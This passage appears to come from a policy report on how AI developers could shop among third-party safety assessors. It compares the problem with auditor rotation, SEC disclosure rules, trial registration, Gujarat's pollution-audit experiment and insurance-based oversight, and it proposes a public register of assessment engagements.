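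The closest existing rule in technology is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for outside audits. It excludes any auditor that has audited the same provider for more than ten consecutive years (text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Before the law passed, the Counter Extremism Project's *Proposed Digital Services Act* (2021) asked for a change of auditor "every several years", arguing that long cooperation makes auditors less free to report bad news. The ten-year limit is too new to have forced a change of auditor, so it provides no evidence yet on whether rotation helps.

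South Africa's audit regulator published a rule in June 2017 requiring companies to change audit firms every ten years. The Supreme Court of Appeal set the rule aside on 31 May 2023, two months after it took effect. According to Webber Wentzel's *Supreme Court of Appeal strikes out the Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Rule*, the court held that the regulator had no power to make it. The regulator had pointed to its general duty to protect the public, but Moonstone's *End of compulsory audit firm rotation rule ‘poses minimal threat’* reports that it had not mentioned that duty when it published the rule. The judgment did not affect the rotation of individual auditors. If Congress wants firm rotation or fixed terms for AI assessors, it would be safer to write them into the bill than to rely on a regulator's general powers.

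## What would have to be disclosed to expose shopping?

To expose opinion shopping, a developer would have to disclose which assessors it consulted, which it dismissed and which findings it left unpublished. Most disclosure rules cover other things, such as who paid the assessor or what the assessor did not examine. Those disclosures don't show whether another assessor refused to sign.

Suppose a developer publishes a favourable report on an agent that handles hospital paperwork. If it discloses the conflict of interest, readers learn that it paid the assessor $400,000. This would barely change a sensible reader's estimate of the agent's safety, because readers already assume that developers pay. If it discloses the scope, readers learn that the assessor tested the agent with web access switched off. This matters a great deal to a hospital that plans to switch web access on, but readers still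 wouldn't know that four other assessors refused. They would learn this if the developer disclosed its search, and in the earlier worked example, knowing about the refusals cut the chance of safety from 78% to 0.3%.

### Changing auditors in public

In 1984, 523 listed American companies changed auditors, 75% more than in 1981. Most were probably looking for a lower price. But the SEC worried that some wanted an auditor who would accept misleading accounts, and in 1988 it tightened its rules on what companies must disclose when they change auditors.

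*Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping* (Rietberg, 1988) gives the example of a manufacturer that wants to keep heavy research spending out of its accounts. It moves the research into a new subsidiary that it funds and largely controls. Its auditor insists on combining the two sets of accounts. A second firm says it would keep them separate, and the manufacturer hires that firm.

Under the 1988 rules, the manufacturer has to report the change publicly on Form 8-K, now within four business days. It must say whether the old auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any disagreements between them during the last two financial years and the period since then, up to the auditor's departure. Romanek, in *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, notes that "disagreement" has a broad meaning here and includes unresolved differences over the scope of an audit that might have affected the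 report.

The manufacturer must also ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account, and file the letter publicly. If the auditor declines to write one, the company should disclose that too, according to SEC staff guidance (2008). This gives the dismissed auditor a chance to contradict the client in public, a chance that the AI assessors' contracts described earlier mostly do not provide.

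The rules also cover part of the search. A manufacturer that consulted its new auditor about the disputed accounting before hiring it generally has to disclose the consultation and the auditor's view. Companies usually report that there was nothing to disclose. For example, in a 2008 filing reproduced by PLI, a legal education provider, a company says it had not consulted PricewaterhouseCoopers beforehand.

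But this duty covers only the firm that the company hires. If three other firms had told the manufacturer to combine the accounts, the manufacturer would not have to mention them. The rules also don't cover a company that threatens to leave its auditor and then gets the opinion it wants. Rietberg adds that an auditor may feel pressure without any threat, because it knows that other firms would sign.

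A company could also fail to file, so in March 1988 the SEC's chief accountant asked the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to consider requiring departing auditors to report missing filings to the SEC themselves (Coulson, 1988, in *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants*). The AICPA (1988) replied that it had asked a committee to consider such a rule, and the profession adopted one that gives auditors five business days to notify the SEC.

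It is hard to tell how much these rules achieved, because they applied to every listed company at once and left no obvious comparison group. They did not end opinion shopping, which Lennox still found among American companies in the late 1990s. Companies rarely report a disagreement, and departing auditors have reason to keep their letters bland, because a frank one might provoke a lawsuit or put off other clients.

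The filings help outsiders look for patterns. According to the American Accounting Association, researchers found more misstatements in the accounts of companies that shopped for opinions, and they suggest that regulators use their statistical model to identify companies that switch auditors after shopping. This approach works with thousands of listed companies, but it would be much harder with five AI developers.

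### Asking the auditor who already knows

Accountants also have a private safeguard. Under a 1986 AICPA standard, an accountant should normally consult the existing auditor before giving another firm's client an opinion on a specific accounting question. In Rietberg's example, the second firm would ask the manufacturer for permission to call the first firm, then hear why the first firm wanted to combine the accounts. The second firm could still disagree, but it could not claim that it didn't know about the dispute.

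This addresses a weakness in the market for AI assessments, where the fifth assessor may not know that four others refused. It also exposes few secrets, because the two professionals who share the information owe the client confidentiality. But the public learns nothing from the call, and nobody outside the profession can count how often it changes an accountant's mind. A client can also avoid the standard by keeping a conversation informal enough. Rietberg, writing two years after the standard appeared, still considered the existing safeguards inadequate.

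### Ratings that never became final

In October 2009 the SEC proposed a rule that targeted shopping more directly. A company that used a credit rating to sell bonds to the public would also have had to disclose preliminary ratings from other agencies. Even a range of possible ratings or a spoken hint would have counted as a preliminary rating. A company that heard "probably BBB" from one agency and then bought an A from another would have had to tell investors about the BBB.

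The SEC never adopted the proposal, so nobody knows how it would have worked. The broad definition would have made it harder to pass off an awkward rating as a preliminary view, but it might also have discouraged issuers with innocent questions from asking agencies for early guidance. The European Union put a similar duty on the agencies instead. From 2009, its rules required them to disclose any complex security that an issuer had submitted for an initial review, even if the issuer never bought a final rating. That is probably the better choice, because an agency that lost the business has less reason than the issuer to hide that it was consulted.

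Since 2007, FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, has required investment banks to disclose conflicts of interest in fairness opinions, which tell a company's board that the price in a merger is fair. When shareholders will see the opinion, the bank must disclose whether its fee depends on the deal going through and whether it has had other significant business with either side in the past two years. It must also say whether it independently checked the information it received. It does not have to say whether another bank had refused to call the price fair. The rule has made fees that depend on the deal visible, but banks still commonly accept them.

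### Registering trials before anyone knows the result

Clinical trials offer the closest parallel to a full record of the search. A drug company that runs several trials and publishes only the successes misleads doctors, much as a developer that publishes only a passing assessment misleads the people who rely on it.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) could measure the problem because the American drug regulator already had a list of trials. Of 74 antidepressant trials, the regulator judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the other 36, 3 were published as the regulator saw them, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 22 were not published. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the regulator's figure was 51%.

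Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would refuse to publish trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients, and a 2007 American law required registration for many trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large heart-disease trials funded by the American government before and after 2000, when researchers began to register them and declare their main outcome in advance. The share reporting a significant benefit fell from 17 of 30 to 2 of 25. Registration is a plausible cause, because it stops researchers from choosing a flattering outcome after seeing the results. But the comparison covers only 55 trials, and the easy improvements in treatment may have run out by then.

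Registration works badly when nobody checks it. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials and found that fewer than half were adequately registered. Among those that were, 31% showed discrepancies between the registered and published main outcomes. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of trials covered by the American reporting law had posted results on time. The regulator could have issued fines for late results but had not. Journals could enforce registration more easily, because an editor can reject a paper on an unregistered trial without going to court.

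### Can disclosure make advice worse?

The main evidence against relying on disclosure comes from an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Volunteers looked briefly at jars of coins from a distance and guessed how much money was in each. Advisers who had seen the jars up close suggested an amount. The guessers always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the guess was high, and the guessers learned of this conflict only in some cases.

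| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Average guess | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate by another $4, but the guessers discounted the advice by only $2.67 more, so their guesses rose. The jars held about $18 on average, and the average guess of the group told of the conflict happened to be close to that. But its guesses for individual jars were less accurate than those of the group that knew nothing of the conflict, and it earned less.

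In later experiments, the same researchers found two reasons for the extra bias. Some advisers exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount their advice, and some felt bias was fairer once they had given a warning. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that listeners can also feel pressure to follow advice they distrust, because rejecting it looks like an accusation.

Disclosure worked better in other experiments. Church and Kuang (2009) found that it reduced bias when investors could also punish the adviser. When Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias when advisers were thinking about a professional duty to put clients first. An AI assessor that has a reputation to lose and can turn work down resembles these advisers more than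 it resembles a student advising a stranger about a jar. But a small assessor with two possible clients may not feel free to turn down either.

The objection applies most strongly to disclosing only the conflict of interest. A reader who learns that the developer paid $400,000 has to guess how much this affected the report, just as the volunteers had to guess how much to subtract. Another assessor's refusal is evidence about the product, so readers can use it without guessing about anyone's motives. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a follow-up by the same researchers, supports this distinction. It reports that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice beside it. A dismissed assessor's statement, published next to the successor's favourable report, would give readers a similar comparison.

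### How a developer could end the federal audit early

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO reports to the government and the developer at the same time, and its report includes any limits on access. The compliance auditor instead delivers its report to the developer, and the 30-day deadline for publishing it starts only then.

Suppose a developer hires a compliance auditor in March. In July the auditor tells the developer that it released a model without running a bioweapons test that its framework requires. The signed report would have to describe this as a material deviation. The developer ends the contract before the auditor signs a report, and pays the invoice in full because the bill forbids payment that depends on the result. Since no report exists, the 30-day deadline never starts.

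The auditor may leave with very little evidence. The bill lets the developer, for security reasons, restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality. In August the developer hires a replacement, which examines a different sample of releases and signs a clean report in November. That report must list the people who worked on the audit and describe its methods, but it need not mention the first auditor. Neither the section on audits nor the one on IVOs requires anyone to report a dismissal.

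Switching auditors would not always work. A careful replacement might notice that the same test is missing, and the developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day if the second audit was late. But a developer that already knows what the first auditor found can look for a replacement less likely to find it.

It is harder to dismiss an IVO early and quietly. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and it may refer any violation of the IVO section to the Attorney General. But its first regular report could be six months away, so a developer could end the engagement in the fifth month over a serious weakness that posed no imminent catastrophic risk.

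One provision could catch some of these cases. A developer that releases a new model must publish a report on the extent to which it used third parties to assess the model, and it may not knowingly give a false impression of this. A developer that named one friendly assessor and left out two that it had dismissed might well be breaking this rule. The rule applies to reports on new models but not to the annual audit.

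### Reports that officials see and the public does not

The developer must publish a summary of each regular IVO report and a redacted copy within 30 days. It must explain its redactions, and officials can ask the Under Secretary to review any that look too broad. The bill is unclear about which version of the compliance audit officials can see. One clause gives them access to the redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. The second clause is more useful, and the final bill should specify that it prevails.

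A worse gap arises when an IVO decides that its earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. It must tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days, but the duty to publish covers only regular reports, and IVO material held by the Under Secretary is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Customers could therefore go on relying on a published report for months after the IVO had withdrawn its conclusion.

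Accountants once faced the same problem. In July 1998 a task force warned SEC staff that the public might never learn of an auditor who withdrew a report without resigning, according to minutes from the Center for Audit Quality (1998). The task force wanted companies to announce withdrawals on Form 8-K, but an SEC official said the relevant item had no deadline. In 2004 the SEC added a separate item with a deadline. The federal AI bill could avoid repeating this history by adding one sentence that requires developers to publish supplemental reports too.

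There should be time to add it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to introduce the bill again. Democrats will control both chambers, according to the election results described by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the bill also needs records made at the time of events, because oversight otherwise begins too late. This is a good reason to record an engagement on the day it starts.

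### Audit cards and STREAM

Researchers have proposed two templates for reporting on AI evaluations. One, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), would have each report state who the assessors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025 from 0 to 2 for how much they disclosed on each of these points. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the assessors tested but only 0.35 for describing access. They averaged 0.15 for explaining how the assessors were chosen and paid, because 3 gave minimal information and the other 17 gave none. Many were developers' accounts of their own testing, where the choice of an outside assessor may hardly be relevant, but the seven reports from METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security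 Institute also scored zero on this point. The scores don't measure the quality of the assessments.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more technical standard for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Its checklist covers which version the assessors tested, which safeguards were switched on, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities and how many times they ran the test. It also covers whether the report describes notable disagreements over what the results mean and states what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. A developer that tested only with its filters on would find that much harder to hide from a reader with this checklist.

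STREAM helps against narrow scoping, and audit cards help with both scope and conflicts of interest, but neither would do much to expose opinion shopping. The STREAM checklist doesn't cover who chose, paid or dismissed an assessor. Audit cards do cover how the developer chose the assessor, and an honest account might mention the others it considered. But a card accompanies a finished report, so an assessment that the developer stopped partway through would never have one.

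### A minimum public record

A register of engagements would fill this gap, provided that each entry began before anyone knew the result. It could be quite short.

| Entry | Who files it, and when | What it would help to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the developer and assessor, and the system to be assessed | Both, within four business days of the start | Assessments that never produced a report |
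| Fee, free model access and other business between them | Both, at the start and every year | Conflicts of interest |
| Question, version and test conditions, with any later changes | Both, at the start and at each change | Narrow scoping |
| Access that the assessor requested and did not get | The assessor, with its report or on leaving | Missing evidence |
| Early termination, with each side's account of the reason | Both, within four business days | Suppression and changes of assessor |
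| Anyone's right to block, delay or edit publication | Both, at the start | Findings that the assessor may not publish |

Two parties would file most entries so that one can expose the other's omission, as in the SEC's system for auditors. If an engagement ends early, the assessor should send its own statement straight to the register. Contracts could not be allowed to forbid this statement, and the law would need to protect assessors from lawsuits over honest statements. Otherwise they would write the same bland letters as departing auditors. The last row would cover terms like the right of written approval that OpenAI reserved in its published excerpts.

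The register also needs a definition of when an engagement starts. Developers will shop before signing if only a signed contract counts, and price enquiries will fill the register if every telephone call does. A workable rule might be that an engagement starts when the assessor receives confidential information about the system or says how it would probably judge the system. Under that rule, the register would include three laboratories that told a developer where they set their thresholds for a model it had described to them, but not a laboratory that only quoted a price.

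The record should cover subcontractors, whom the FRONTIER Act allows IVOs to use. The SEC's small-company version of the auditor rules, *Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure* (2007), similarly covered the departure of a significant subsidiary's auditor if the main auditor had relied on that auditor's work.

Even without a law, customers and insurers could refuse to rely on a report unless the assessment was registered when it began, much as medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered at the start. This would work best for large buyers, who can insist on the condition and check that the developer has met it.

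A register would also produce false alarms. Readers would struggle to tell whether a developer dismissed an assessor for poor work or for an awkward finding, and would sometimes blame the wrong party. Statements from both sides would help but would not always establish the reason. A register would still miss developers that can predict which assessor will pass their system, or that get a favorable opinion by threatening to change assessors.

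### Keeping secrets without hiding refusals

Developers have a fair objection to registering work on products they have not announced. If an entry described an assessment of a new agent's ability to trade shares, competitors would learn what was coming. To deal with a similar problem, the American register of clinical trials can withhold an entry on a new medical device from the public until the regulator approves the device. An AI register could seal an entry until the developer releases the system or a fixed period, perhaps a year, has passed, whichever comes first. The entry's date would still prove that the engagement existed before the result. Without the fixed period, a developer could keep an awkward entry sealed by using the system only inside the company.

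Some details must stay secret permanently for security reasons. If an assessor leaves after finding prompts that get a model to explain how to culture a pathogen, nobody should publish the prompts. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments and for the developer. The public could then learn that the assessor left after reporting a serious failure in the biological safeguards, while a government institute could receive the prompts. STREAM similarly allows a developer to withhold sensitive details from the published report if an independent body sees them and provides a statement for the report.

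Even a brief public statement may help attackers find a weakness while the developer is still repairing the safeguard. In that case, a delay of a few weeks would be reasonable if an official, rather than the developer, decided when it ended. Fees, dates and the names of dismissed assessors give attackers no comparable help. American listed companies already publish what they pay their auditors.

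## What happens when the developer no longer chooses or pays the assessor?

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported much more truthfully when researchers assigned them to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee and had others repeat some of their measurements. This is the best evidence on what happens when the client no longer controls the assessor, though the experiment changed several things at once. There are at least four ways to do the same for AI, but each gives someone other than the developer a reason to pressure the assessor, and each needs expertise or money that is scarce.

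### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The board certified auditors, rechecked their qualifications every two years and could strike them off for false reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite this licensing and compulsory rotation, the board trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

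Judging by the prices, the likely reason was that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (then about $800), but plants said they paid 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the board, on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors. Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within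 a couple of weeks.

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same. Near the end of that year, the colleges also back-checked some plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors.

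| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False compliance (the gap between the two) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

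"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors who made up a number apparently chose one that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and most of those that remained concerned water pollution.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants the firm had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. So the same firm reported differently depending on how it got the job, which means the new system's effect did not come only from attracting honest firms.

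About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at comparison plants, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty comparison plants, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters.

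Those plants were the most likely to be penalised after an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Truthful audits changed behaviour where a penalty was likely to follow. They did not affect plants that ignored the duty to file an audit, and roughly three in ten plants in both groups filed none in a given year.

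### Which part of the package worked?

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, so every plant in the new system got all of them. They argue that the changes depended on one another. If a regulator assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the work, the auditors will skip measurements. If the regulator raises the fee but nobody checks the results, auditors can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Back-checks are less effective if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins clients. If a central pool pays the auditors but plants choose them, plants can keep shopping for lenient ones.

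Two results hint at the effects of individual parts of the reform. When assigned auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. They all moved to the new pay at once, so this comparison was not randomised, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. After a back-check of one of their clients, audit firms also seemed to report more accurately at plants that had hired them directly. Checking may therefore help even when the client still chooses the auditor, though Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

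The experiment is therefore weak support for a rule that changes only who pays. It also concerned a measurement that two competent people can repeat with the same equipment. An outsider can rerun an AI test in much the same way if they have the same version of the model. A judgement that a safeguard is good enough is much harder to back-check, because a second assessor may honestly disagree.

### What Gujarat kept

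The board approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent and did not introduce them until January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that someone would double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that on-site back-checks had still not started, and that officials scrutinised only the reports. No official explained why, but 3ie, which had helped to fund the experiment, suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been responsible.

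Gujarat thus adopted a version of the policy that nobody had tested. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on air pollution in the state, examined audits of 26 plants from 2017 to 2019. Some of the auditors' air readings did not match the board's inspection reports or the plants' continuous monitors. The mismatches may be innocent, since emissions vary from day to day, but this is hard to tell without prompt back-checks. The audit reports were also not public.

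Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the scheme and kept self-certification instead. Neither state had an existing body of auditors or a court order to build on. India adopted national rules on environmental auditors in August 2025, but accounts differ on how auditors are chosen. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that plants may also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. If plants can hire their own auditors for the audits that regulators rely on, India will have brought back the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

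### The American plan to assign rating agencies

The United States came close to taking a similar choice away from banks. On 13 May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken, a Democrat, with Republican co-sponsors (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Amendment Ending Credit Rating Conflicts of Interests Passes Senate*, 2010). It would have created a board under the SEC to choose the agency that gave each complex debt security its initial rating. According to Vote Smart's *Credit Rating Agency Board*, the board would have had to consider methods such as a lottery or rotation, and issuers could not have requested a particular agency.

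Supporters doubted that more competition would help under the existing system. Americans for Financial Reform (2011) argued that competition improves quality only if firms compete on quality. In the models discussed earlier, rating agencies may compete on leniency instead.

Standard & Poor's opposed having an official body assign rating agencies, according to International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters*. It said assignment could reduce competition and innovation and make ratings more alike. Investors might also see the official body's choice of agency as a government endorsement of the rating, and rely on that rating too heavily. The Financial Services Roundtable, an industry group, told the SEC that assignment would be costly and untested, and that every way of paying agencies creates unavoidable conflicts of interest.

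The point about innovation has some merit, because an agency that gets its work by lottery earns nothing extra by building a better model. The board could give more work to agencies whose ratings prove accurate, as the Gujarat researchers paid more for accurate readings, but it might wait years for enough bonds to default to judge accuracy. The worry about endorsement is harder to answer. Investors trusted ratings too much even when banks chose the agencies, and official endorsement is unlikely to make them more sceptical.

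Assignment also creates a risk that the industry will capture the assigning board. The board would decide which agencies qualified and how much business each received, so agencies and banks would have strong reason to lobby over who was appointed to the board. Debadityo Sinha of the research group Vidhi Legal raised a similar worry about the new Indian body that certifies auditors, telling Mongabay India that it could become "pliant to industry or government pressures" unless it was independent.

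The Star Tribune reported that negotiators from the two chambers replaced the amendment with a two-year study. The final law required the SEC to set up an assignment system after the study, but only as it judged necessary or appropriate in the public interest. The study went to Congress in December 2012 and mainly recommended a roundtable, which took place in May 2013 (Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*). The SEC never set up the system, so this history is evidence about politics more than about whether assignment works.

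### Four designs for AI

| Design | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | New conflict | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment from a licensed list | A public body | The developer, at a fee the body sets | Assessors want to please officials; developers lobby over the list | Few qualified assessors |
| Pooled levy | Depends on the law | All large developers | The largest contributors may press the fund | Money is available, but expertise takes time to build |
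| Government evaluation | The government | Taxpayers | The government may also want its AI industry to win | Substantial in Britain, much thinner in the United States |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer cares about claims, which are not the same as harm | Insurers offer little cover for large losses |

**Assignment** would need the smallest change to the federal bill. The FRONTIER Act already has officials license IVOs, so Congress could also let those officials choose which IVO assesses each developer. In the earlier example, four strict assessors each passed 5% of unsafe systems and a lax one passed 60%, so a developer that could try all five got about 67% of its unsafe systems through. If an official instead picks one of the five at random and its verdict is final, 16% get through.

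Random assignment would hurt honest developers. The strict assessors in that example passed only 70% of safe systems. Even if the lax one passed 90%, a randomly chosen assessor would refuse a safe system 26% of the time, whereas a developer who could keep trying different assessors would almost always get a safe system passed. A fair scheme would need to let developers appeal to a second assessor and put both verdicts on the record so that readers could weigh them.

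A lottery also works badly when few assessors are qualified. If only one licensed IVO understands biological weapons, the official has no real choice, and a draw that ignored expertise could send a cybersecurity firm to judge a question about pathogens. The official could first list the IVOs qualified for each subject and then draw from that list. But if only two IVOs make the list, whoever writes the qualifications can largely decide the result. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an assessor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would at an AI developer.

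Fees would be harder to set than in Gujarat, where every auditor took much the same measurements. If an official sets the fee too low, the IVO will skip measurements, as Gujarat's auditors did before the experiment. But simply accepting the IVO's estimate gives it a reason to find more work.

A pooled levy on developers could easily raise enough money. Suppose five developers have combined annual revenue of $100 billion, and each needs a $5 million assessment every year. A levy of 0.025% of revenue would cover the total. The fund could also pay for tests that no developer had asked for, or train new assessors. But if developers still chose who received the money, assessors would have the same reason as before to keep them happy. A levy would therefore have to be combined with a system that assigns assessors to developers, or at least with a fund board that awards the contracts.

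Backers of the research funded the central pool in Gujarat, so the experiment there is not evidence for a levy on industry. If five developers paid such a levy, one of them might supply 40% of the budget. That developer could not withhold a compulsory payment, but it could lobby for a lower rate after a harsh report. Fixing the rate for several years would reduce that threat.

**Government evaluation** removes the commercial client. Officials with security clearances can also work with material on biological or nuclear weapons that a private assessor could not easily obtain. But even the well-funded UK AI Security Institute has a reason to stay on good terms with developers if its access depends on their consent. A government also has a stake in the results if it has promised voters an AI boom or buys the models for its own military.

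Public inspectorates can also easily be left understaffed, as Gujarat's own pollution board was. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the number of permits the board had granted under three sets of pollution rules more than tripled between 2008 and 2020, while the number of samples it tested a year rose by only a quarter. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts. An AI institute would have the same problem if the number of models grew faster than its budget, and its best staff could earn far more at the companies they were testing. The institute would need much less capacity to back-check a fifth of private assessors' tests than to do every assessment itself.

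### An insurer with its own money at stake

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law & AI essay in AI Frontiers, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of verifiers chosen by developers. The insurer would choose the assessor, use the findings to set the premium or refuse cover, and pay if the developer caused harm, so it would risk its own money by accepting a flattering report. By contrast, an independent verification organization (IVO) under the federal bill would be almost immune from lawsuits.

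The developer would still choose its insurer, so it could shop for the one with the least demanding assessor, and an insurer desperate for business might agree to a lenient assessment. But that insurer would be taking on the risk it had failed to examine, which would give it a stronger reason to be careful than a lenient auditor in Gujarat had.

How well this works depends on how much of the harm the insurer would have to pay for. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a model causes $50 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million. An assessment that halves the risk reduces the expected damage by $250 million a year but saves the insurer only $5 million. The insurer would spend $2 million on it but not $20 million. If victims could prove the developer liable only one time in four,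 the insurer's saving would drop to $1.25 million, and even a $2 million assessment would cost the insurer more than it saved.

Insurers may also find that spending on lawyers pays off better than spending on safety. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cases in cyber insurance where lawyers supplied by the insurer, rather than the attacked company itself, suppressed outside investigators' findings. The lawyers stopped the investigators from sharing those findings with the company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout proposes disclosure rules and clearer liability as remedies, including liability without proof of negligence for some catastrophes.

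Trout is otherwise fairly hopeful about insurance. Early nuclear insurers had almost no accident data, yet they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of operating a reactor, which proved roughly right. A government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. Crude pricing can help too, since a premium that rises with the scale of a developer's business makes rapid expansion more expensive. Trout works for an AI insurance company but finished the research before joining it. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI cover in ways that lead developers to reduce the risks.

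The immediate difficulty is finding an insurer willing to sell the policy. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover, and that insurers have balked at covering lawsuits over harms much smaller than a catastrophe. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that AI exclusions are spreading through standard policies while insurers lack data on the frequency and size of losses. A law requiring cover that nobody would sell could stop releases altogether, just as sales of some bonds stopped in 2010 when the rating agencies refused to be quoted.

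Some losses are also too big for the insurance industry to cover. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, after which many limited cover for terrorism or stopped selling it, and the American government had to intervene. Trout puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at about $16 trillion. No insurer could pay for an AI-assisted pandemic on that scale, so none would have a financial reason to distinguish it from a pandemic a hundredth of the size.

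Several arrangements could increase insurance capacity. Developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which would give each a reason to watch the others. Trout points out that nuclear operators did this. But the nuclear industry has many more members than frontier AI, and a $10 billion loss split among five developers would cost each $2 billion. The developers would also own the insurer that hired their assessors, so they might all prefer lenient ones. If a mutual fails, the government could require insurers to share the risk through a joint company, which would be more independent and probably more expensive.

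CSIS suggests preparing a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which combines private insurance, industry contributions and a limit on liability for nuclear accidents. The backstop would make private cover easier to sell, but it would also give insurers less reason to investigate the worst outcomes. A government that bears those losses would need to do some of the investigating itself.

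Any compulsory scheme should also forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Large technology companies already use captives for other risks. A captive would choose and pay the assessor on the developer's behalf, which would recreate the client-pays model.

### The case for letting developers choose

Many people who want outside verification would still let developers choose the verifier. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this approach "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. The policy analyst Dean Ball compares a similar scheme to bank supervision. Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, and Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026.

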